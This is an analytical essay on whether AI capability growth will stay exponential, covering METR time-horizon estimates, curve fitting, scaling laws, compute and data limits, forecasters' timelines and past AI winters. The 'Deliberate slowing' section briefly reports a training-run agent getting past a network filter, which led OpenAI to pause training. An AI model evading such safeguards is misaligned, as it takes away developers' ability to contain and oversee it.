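An exponential curve and one that levels off are only one doubling apart after more than two years, when the second reaches its midpoint. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, or 2.7 doublings. A single measurement that uncertain can't show whether progress is still exponential or has reached the midpoint of a curve that will never quite double again.

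The growth rate is a better clue, because it has already halved by the midpoint. But METR would need accurate horizons for several models in a row to see it fall, and it measures the newest models least accurately. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% regardless of how the analysis treated uncertainty in the human times. That makes the past trend more trustworthy, but a slowdown in the last few months would barely change an average over several years.

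METR's method also doesn't explain why the growth would be exponential. Fithian notes that it estimates the models' horizons without using their release dates. The exponential pattern appears when someone plots the results against time.

### An attempt to fit a levelling-off curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. The paper presents the curve as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential, not as a forecast, and says that continued exponential growth is also plausible. A later version for the conference ICML has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still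 says that the aim is to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are.

Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This gap is not decisive, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the mean squared error itself, which depends mostly on the few models with the longest horizons. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so mistaking two minutes for four counts as much as mistaking two hours for four.

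Another result from Ge and colleagues shows that these errors are weak evidence about the shape of the trend. They fitted a more complicated exponential model that includes METR's curve as a special case, so it could have fitted the data at least as well. But because they used a different fitting method, its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's. They concede that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

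The simple logistic curve soon failed. At its midpoint, the best models had horizons of roughly 1.5 to 2.3 hours, which implies a ceiling of about three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Part of the jump came from METR's larger task collection, which also raised GPT-5's horizon. Adjusting for that would lift the ceiling to about seven hours at most, which is still below the bottom of Mythos's interval. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the Wharton School group first place in a "hall of fame" of people who saw an S-curve too soon. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, also turned out to be too slow.

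Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as the ability of the base model multiplied by the boost from reasoning, each with its own logistic curve. They estimate that the base-model curve passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would pass its midpoint in June 2026. They also prove that a product of several such curves, with midpoints spread out in time, grows exponentially at first, slows each time one of the curves levels off, and goes flat after the last one does. With three equally fast curves, the growth rate would fall to two-thirds of its initial value, then to a third, then to zero.

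Air speed records have a similar history. Alexander describes three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop the next type. On this view, language models will need another breakthrough as large as reasoning to keep improving exponentially.

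The second model's projection stays close to METR's original trend until July 2026 and then flattens, so the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos don't test the predicted plateau. The estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, counts against a plateau. But it is one rough estimate from a few months after the predicted flattening, and a slowdown could easily take longer to show.

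When Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, it scored each curve on data the curve had not been fitted to. This reduces the risk of choosing a curve only because it is flexible. But all the data still come from the past, and a curve that predicts last year's results well may fail next year.

### Whether a time horizon has a ceiling

Some measures, such as percentage scores, have to level off. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects to charts that draw exponential curves through scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, because the curves soon pass 100%. The objection is correct, but it doesn't help predict whether ability will plateau. A score may flatten near 100% only because the test has too few hard questions to measure further improvement.

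A time horizon has no such limit, since there is always a longer task. But METR can measure horizons only as far as its tasks allow, and an evaluator who kept using tasks that had become too easy could wrongly conclude that models had stopped improving.

If a model's success rate levelled off at 60% as tasks got longer, its 50% horizon would be infinite, although it would still fail four long tasks in ten. This is why Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. They add that forecasters strongly disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially.

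*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon would be infinite for a model that matched or beat the testers at every task length. It doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. Beating the testers is less impressive than it sounds, because each was new to the project and many failed the longer tasks.

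Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a fairly straight line, but by Naam's rule of thumb, this line corresponds to an 80% horizon that doubles about every four months. So two people can agree about what each model can do and still disagree about whether progress is exponential.

### Transistors, clock speeds and airliners

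Perhaps other technologies can show how long steady progress tends to last. The table compares three measures that once rose quickly.

| Measure | Early rise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in a processor | 2,300 in 1971 (Intel 4004) | 134 billion in 2023 (Apple M2 Ultra), a doubling every two years for 52 years |
| Processor clock speed | 0.74 MHz in 1971 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, about 12 doublings | 6.2 GHz in 2024, less than one further doubling |
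| Airliner cruising speed | About 330 km/h in 1936 (DC-3) to 900 km/h in 1958 (Boeing 707) | About 900 km/h in 2011 (Boeing 787) |

The first two rows describe the same product. In the early 2000s, both trends had held for three decades. Extending them would have predicted transistor counts correctly but put clock speeds above 500 GHz by 2024, far higher than they actually were. Faster switching made chips too hot, so manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processing cores on each chip. Similarly, language models' 50% horizons could keep rising while their 99% horizons hardly move.

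Airliners stopped getting faster for a different reason. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was too expensive for most routes, and no supersonic airliner replaced it. A technology can therefore stop improving in everyday use even when engineers know how to improve it further.

Speech recognition missed its predicted dates for decades before it succeeded, so those who concluded from the missed dates that it would never work were also wrong. Pieraccini recalls a list, compiled by Matthew Paul Thomas in 2005, of Bill Gates's public predictions since 1997. At various times, Gates had expected speech recognition to become mainstream by 2007, 2002, 2008, 2003, 2010 and 2015.

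A forecaster who compares language models with transistors will expect decades of growth, while one who compares them with airliners will expect growth to stop soon. The transistor comparison has some support because language models run on chips. The airliner comparison does too, because language model development has depended on rapidly growing spending, as supersonic flight did.

Alexander's examples are all trends that lasted longer than forecasters expected. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that birth rates would stop falling, but the rates kept falling. Solar forecasters predicted each year that growth would level off, and it didn't. These forecasts were wrong, but Alexander chose them because they were wrong. A list of trends that people extended too far, such as processor clock speeds and airliner speeds, would suggest the opposite. To learn how often steady trends continue,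 someone would have to choose the trends before knowing how they turned out.

### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

Alexander suggests that people who have no idea what drives a trend should give it an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. In his example, if a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely, but if the sign says 100,000 years ago, it would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive in the last hour of the wait.

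The rule assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is *a* years old lasts at least another *y* years if that fraction is *a*/(*a* + *y*) or less, so

chance of lasting *y* more years = *a* / (*a* + *y*)

Alexander counts the growth of language models from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote. Under the rule, it had an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two.

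The same formula applies to the fourth premise. The faster trend, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, began in 2024 and is about 2.8 years old. It would have to last another 2.8 to 5.1 years to bring success on 40-hour tasks to 99.9%, depending on the shape of the success curve. The formula gives it a 50% chance of lasting the shorter time and a 36% chance of lasting the longer one. The slower trend, with a doubling time of seven months, has lasted longer but would need another 5.5 to 10 years, and its chances are 56% and 41%. None of these chances is close to certainty. The remaining probability is not all stagnation, because a trend can also end by speeding up, as the seven-month trend apparently did in 2024.

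The main objection to the rule is that we don't observe trends at random moments or in complete ignorance. The rule would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, which we reject because we know something about ageing. Most people also became interested in language models only after their progress had become impressive. If booms attract the most attention near their peak, the trend may be closer to its end than the rule implies.

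Alexander offers the rule as a default and accepts that knowledge of the causes should replace it. He asks anyone who expects an early plateau to explain either their model of AI progress or why they reject the default. That is fair, but it applies to optimists too. Someone who is 95% sure that horizons will keep doubling for another five years is far more confident than the rule justifies, and also needs to explain why.

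### Sceptics who predicted a plateau too early

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which had a time horizon about eight times that of GPT-3.5. But Marcus also complained that models were unreliable, and he was closer to the truth about that, since they still make things up.

In October 2023 Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were reasons to think the technology had reached a plateau, and that GPT-5 might not be much better than GPT-4, though he said he could be wrong. GPT-5's horizon turned out to be more than 30 times as long as GPT-4's. Gates had been too optimistic about speech recognition and too pessimistic about language models, which is a reason to doubt forecasts based on an expert's general attitude to technology.

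Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. He may have been right about that stage, and Ge and colleagues' estimate for base models has its midpoint in the same month. But reasoning models kept overall performance rising, so the trend in pre-training was a poor guide to progress in the whole field.

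Twyman reports that Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, concluded in early 2026 that AI was in a slump, then changed his mind about two months later. He thought the key breakthrough had been Claude Opus 4.5, which was already available when he reached his first conclusion.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that larger groups also underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament, it asked how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave an average of 8.6%, and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

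### Optimists who moved their dates

The best-known optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It described AI taking over its own development and surpassing people at nearly everything in 2027. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the group's new model had moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder to May 2031 and of superintelligence to July 2034.

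Marcus treated the delay as a vindication. In November 2025, after the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his own dates back, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term. That prediction can't be confirmed until the term ends in January 2029. Marcus also cited Kokotajlo as now agreeing that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That support didn't last, because by April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

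The original *AI 2027* scenario may yet turn out roughly right about the year, but its projections for real work have been poor. Naam says it projected that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. On his figures for OpenAI and Google, it overestimates the length of the real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Sceptics have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, while *AI 2027* overestimated how much work those scores would translate into. Both errors are possible at once because the benchmarks don't represent ordinary work very well.

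### What forecasters expect now

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

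The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. The forecasters calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Zvi notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

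The group's different methods produce different dates from much the same evidence:

- Keeping only the runs of their existing model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027.
- A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
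- Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

Several of the methods that agree on 2027 depend on data from Anthropic, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The earliest date is also doubtful because it comes from the few runs of a model that had assigned a very low probability to the observed speed-up. If the model was wrong about the speed-up, it may also be wrong about what follows. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. There is also some dispute about the speed-up itself. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

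In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that the evidence points to earlier dates but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Official bodies make much weaker predictions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has scenarios to 2030 in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and it rules none of them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not commit to one outcome either. Ranges this wide are hard to prove wrong, but they give governments a reason to plan for more than one outcome.

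The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much longer wait. When surveyed in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But automating all white-collar work is a comparable milestone, and Lifland and colleagues think it could well happen before 2028.

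The panel answered months before METR reported on Anthropic, which may explain part of the gap of more than twenty years. But its members could already see horizons and benchmark scores rising. They probably disagree with the AI Futures Project less about the shape of those curves than about what has been driving them and how long that can continue.

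## What has driven progress and what could slow it

Developers have improved language models by using more computing power, more text and more reinforcement learning, by letting models work longer on each answer, and by finding better algorithms. Each of these has its own limit, so examining them separately is a better test of premise 4, that the rise will continue for long enough, than extending the past trend. Computing power comes first because its effect on prediction error follows an unusually regular formula.

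### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. For computing power it is

*L* = *aC*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the reducible prediction error, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a* and *α* are constants. The error is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a text. The reducible part leaves out what no model could ever predict, such as whether a writer will choose "big" or "large".

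In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish reported that a language model's loss *L*, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls in proportion to *C*^(−*α*), where *C* is the computing power used in training and *α* is about 0.05. Halving the loss therefore requires multiplying *C* by 2^(1/*α*), which is 2²⁰, or about a million. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train models has doubled every six months, according to Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). At that rate, a millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, or ten years.

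The 2020 formula had no floor, so it treated all of the error as reducible. In a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula with a floor. Their formula implies an *α* of about 0.15 for the error above the floor. Halving that error takes about 100 times more computing, or a little over three years of growth.

### Coveney and Succi's wall

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that the small exponents severely limit how much models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions. They call making models reliable enough for scientific work "intractable by any reasonable measure". They also suspect that errors accumulate because of the mechanism that lets these models learn, which turns bell-shaped distributions of inputs into outputs with other shapes. Larger datasets worsen the problem because they contain more chance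 correlations, whatever the data are about. Coveney and Succi think some future AI could avoid these limits, but that this will take much more insight into the structure of each problem.

The argument would be very strong if failures fell in proportion to *L*. Going from 99% to 99.9% success means cutting failures tenfold, which would take 10²⁰ times more computing with an *α* of 0.05. Even with an *α* of 0.15, each further tenfold cut would take about 5 million times more computing, or 11 years of growth.

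But success on a task can rise sharply while *L* hardly moves, because *L* is an average over every token and only a few tokens may decide whether an answer is right. Suppose an answer of 20,000 tokens contains 20 at which the model must choose correctly, and the rest don't matter. If the chance of a correct choice at each of the 20 rises from 50% to 99%, the chance that the answer is right rises from one in a million to 82%. The average error over the answer falls by only 0.0007, while the average for ordinary text is typically around 2.

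*L* could also fall by the same 0.0007 because the model had become slightly better at placing commas. A scaling law alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a model's answers will become reliable.

Many of the later gains also came from sources that the 2020 formula doesn't cover. According to amistrongeryet, in *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, people had thought progress came mainly from ever-larger training runs, and had seriously discussed spending $100 billion on a single run by 2027. Then OpenAI added reasoning training with o1, and DeepSeek came close to o1's performance on a comparatively small budget.

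WeirdML V2, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, fits this account. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks.

Coveney and Succi's conclusion could still be right, since nobody has shown a language model completing long scientific tasks 99.9% of the time. But the small exponent is not a good reason to think that no model ever will.

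### Computing power, electricity and memory chips

If the computing used for training doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year. If chips also do 40% more calculation per unit of electricity each year and training runs don't get longer, the largest runs will need nearly three times as much power each year as the year before. A developer that trained on one gigawatt today, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need 23 gigawatts in three years. Windows on Theory argues more generally that exponential growth in inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain.

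Developers can spread a run over several sites, but they still have to find the electricity. In *Dutch Disease and the Emasculation Risks of American AI*, the commentator Warwick Powell argues that generating capacity and grid connections are the most acute physical constraint on American AI. He notes that data centres need power around the clock and compete with other users for grid access and new transmission lines. Powell is arguing against the scale of the boom, but the arithmetic above gives him some support.

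Memory chips are another constraint. To produce each token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, so a fast processor with too little memory sits idle much of the time. In a US Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and that prices have risen for their direct inputs, including memory chips. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but a new factory takes years to reach full production.

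These shortages probably won't halt growth soon. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that power and chip supplies would allow a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, which is roughly what fourfold annual growth would produce. The estimate is of what would be physically possible if companies were willing to pay. On this estimate, growth could not be much faster, and a delay of a year or two in building power plants would slow it below its present rate.

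### Text

The supply of human writing may run short sooner. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, and expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

The Chinchilla study found that developers get the best results when they enlarge a model and its training text at the same rate. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text, so developers with four times as much compute should train a model twice as large on twice as much text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If that amount doubled every year, it would reach about 300 trillion in 2028.

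If developers run out of public text, they can train on good text more than once, license private archives, or use images and video. Models can also write new training text, though this works best where a program can discard the mistakes. Running out of public text would therefore make the first stage of training less productive but would not stop it.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

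In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said reinforcement learning for language models was only beginning to show its potential (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*). Developers could expand it very quickly at first because they had been spending so little on it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half the budget, the same increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

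Toby Ord, whose half-life model of agents appeared earlier, thinks this period of progress from relatively little computing is ending. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated from published charts that 100 times more reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it use 10 times more computing on each answer. A pass-or-fail grade also gives training at most one bit of information, however long the attempt takes, so models learn less from longer tasks for the same amount of computing.

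The other way to get better results is to let the model work longer, but a company pays for that every time someone uses the model. Ord therefore thinks much of the recent progress came from increases that developers can't afford to repeat for long. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

If prices keep falling this fast, high costs at the frontier would delay wide use by months rather than prevent it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score and the benchmark, with a median of 50. At the median rate, a problem that takes $1,000 of computing to solve today would take $20 within a year.

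The price data cover only levels of performance that some model has already reached, so they don't refute the rest of Ord's argument. The first company to reach the next level still has to pay the full cost of getting there. Ord's forecast also concerns 2027 onwards, so the fast progress of 2026 doesn't refute it. But his argument depends on how much reinforcement learning it takes to match the gain from longer answers. The estimate of that amount is too uncertain to support the argument, because it comes from a handful of charts and better training methods could change it.

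Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that can be graded, and the lack of them already limits progress on work such as hospital plans or research strategies.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computing. Amodei estimated in 2025, according to The Decoder, that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls perhaps fourfold a year. Together with fourfold annual growth in computing, this amounts to a sixteenfold annual increase in effective computing, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the old methods. That would halve the time needed to reach any point on the scaling law, compared with growth in computing alone.

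A shortage of computing power could slow progress in algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas, and some that work on a small model fail on a large one. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would move about five times faster with ten times more computing power.

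If the magazine is right, AI systems that did researchers' work would speed up progress less than one might hope, because a shortage of something else is holding it back. The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from Anthropic.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether something was about to slow progress. According to passages Zvi quotes, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and spending on agents, and surveys of employees. They also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

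METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, which means the company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. According to Infobae, Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Computing power may still have contributed to progress, but it had not begun to grow faster, so it couldn't explain why progress sped up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025.

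METR considered whether a lack of algorithmic ideas, computing power for training, computing power for experiments, or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It concluded that none of these would hold the company back much, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived.

Outsiders can check very little of METR's report, originally about 100 pages long, because of Anthropic's redactions. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked on the 2020 scaling law, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

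METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* mentions that the companies give it access to their models. METR also criticised Anthropic, its host, concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. So there is little reason to suspect METR of favouring Anthropic, but an honest error would be hard for anyone else to find. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own team did not fully agree.

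### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The economists Imas and Garicano offer a more ordinary explanation, which is that spending and other inputs grew faster. Naam notes that their analysis does not establish how much of the acceleration came from AI. He adds that much of the acceleration visible in public data was Anthropic catching up with its leading competitors.

The economists' explanation is easier to reconcile with METR's findings than it looks. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing, but a company can also spend money on staff, on data and on computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concentrates on experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

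software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

and labour includes work done by AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, Tadepalli argues, the company had a strong reason to give them more computing to match. Counting that increase separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The formula shows roughly why. If labour and computing both grew 1.9-fold, progress would also be 1.9 times as fast. Labour would contribute a factor of 1.42 and computing a factor of 1.33. Even if AI supplied all the extra labour, it would therefore account for only 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, and other causes would reduce its share further.

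A forecast has to separate the contributions of AI and computing, because AI can't continue to speed up research in the same way if the supply of computing stops keeping pace. This is true even though one can reasonably give AI credit for the computing too, since Anthropic would not have bought as much of it for less productive researchers.

The size of this effect depends on the exponents. The Gemini researcher guessed that ten times more computing would make research five times faster, which implies an exponent on computing of about 0.7. If the two exponents add up to 1, the exponent on labour is about 0.3. The table shows how much faster progress would become if only labour increased.

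| Increase in research labour | Speed-up if labour's exponent is 0.55 | Speed-up if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 12-fold | 3.9 times | 2.1 times |
| 100-fold | 12.6 times | 4.0 times |

These speed-ups apply only to software progress. Total progress also depends on larger training runs, which AI researchers don't directly speed up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making labour four times as fast would make overall AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

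With the lower exponent, the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported would fit METR's figure of 1.9 quite well, but the staff's estimate is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. People also judge their own productivity badly. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own productivity.

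Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, because agents can produce long programs with almost no effort from the user.

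Anthropic also reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August and collaborated on about 90% of its staff's work (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). These figures measure how widely researchers use Claude, but not how much it speeds up their work.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes an expert workshop in July 2025 where some observers expected AI research assistants to lead to rapid acceleration, while others saw them as an extension of existing software tools. The evidence from Anthropic makes the second view harder to hold. Even if AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, its contribution is large for a technology that contributed hardly anything a few years ago. But acceleration that depends on spending will last only as long as companies can raise the money and buy the chips.

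### Deliberate slowing

Developers could also slow down on purpose. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after the breach of Hugging Face, it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After an agent in another training run got past a network filter on 20 September, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

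That second pause did not last in its original form, since OpenAI is now willing to train frontier models without live internet access.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. It said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Its other training continued. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August–September and in September–October. The last run ended after Amodei's 12 September call for the whole industry to slow down.

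Pauses this short have little effect on the trend. If horizons double every 3.6 months and progress stops completely for two weeks, the horizon ends up about 9% shorter than it would have been. A company that stops alone also lets its competitors catch up, which is why Amodei wanted a joint slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. A binding agreement could still slow progress more than any shortage, and another incident like the Hugging Face breach might make such an agreement more likely.

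A slowdown of this kind would count against premise 4, but it would not show that the technology had reached a limit. Reliable systems could even arrive sooner if developers used the time to make existing models more dependable.

### Which limits could bind by 2029

Shortages of electricity and memory chips are the most likely to slow the growth of computing within three years, because demand is growing much faster than anyone can build power plants and factories. The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning could end sooner, perhaps in 2027, if Ord is right about its cost. Public text may run out around 2028, but developers have more substitutes for text than for electricity. None of these limits is likely to stop progress altogether.

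The next table shows roughly how much a slowdown in either computing or algorithms would matter. It starts from fourfold annual growth in each and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, and assumes that each doubling of the horizon requires the same increase in effective computing. The last column gives the wait until models complete 99.9% of 40-hour tasks, for the range of success curves used earlier.

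| Growth in computing per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Wait for 99.9% at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4-fold | 3.6 months | 2.8 to 5.1 years |
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 4.8 months | 3.8 to 6.8 years |
| None | 4-fold | 7.2 months | 5.6 to 10 years |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 2.9 months | 2.3 to 4.1 years |

In the last row, AI-assisted research doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, which more than makes up for slower growth in computing. The third row is probably too optimistic, because if computing stopped growing, researchers would have no additional capacity for experiments and algorithms would also improve more slowly.

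## Past collapses of AI funding and whether one could recur

Developers can keep enlarging their training runs only while somebody pays for them. In the AI winters that began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, funders lost patience with AI research and withdrew much of their money.

A winter need not coincide with stagnation, so funding and progress can combine in four ways:

| | Funding holds up | Funding collapses |
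|---|---|---|
| **Progress continues** | Language models from 2023 to 2026 | Statistical machine learning in the early 1990s, which advanced in research labs during the second winter |
| **Progress stalls** | The plateau that Carlini imagines, in which companies keep building products on models that have almost stopped improving | Machine translation in the United States after 1966 |

A lasting stall in progress would make premise 4 of the trend argument false whether or not funding collapsed. If funding collapsed but progress continued, the premise might still be false, because progress would probably be slower.

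### Machine translation and the first winter

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers thought machine translation might be a solved problem within three to five years. American agencies that wanted to read Soviet science spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade.

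In 1966 a committee called ALPAC reviewed machine translation research for the US agencies that funded it. It found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It also found no shortage of human translators. The agencies ended most of their support, and American research on machine translation nearly disappeared for a decade.

Other researchers had made larger promises. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a person could do. These researchers' programs could solve puzzles and small planning problems, but the methods broke down on bigger ones. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and a million billion fifteen-step plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second would take a tenth of a second to search all the five-step plans and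 32 years to search all the fifteen-step plans.

The mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" central to his 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. Britain then cut its support for AI research at all but a few universities.

The US military research agency DARPA spent about $15 million on a five-year project to make computers understand speech. By 1976 one program, Harpy, had met the target of handling a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, though only by severely restricting what speakers could say. Despite this measurable progress, DARPA declined to fund a successor because the result was still far from anything it could use.

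A handful of public agencies paid for nearly all this work, so one critical report could remove most of a field's funding. Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), which compares past booms with the present one, dates the first AI winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. Machine translation had lost its funding several years earlier.

### Expert systems and the second winter

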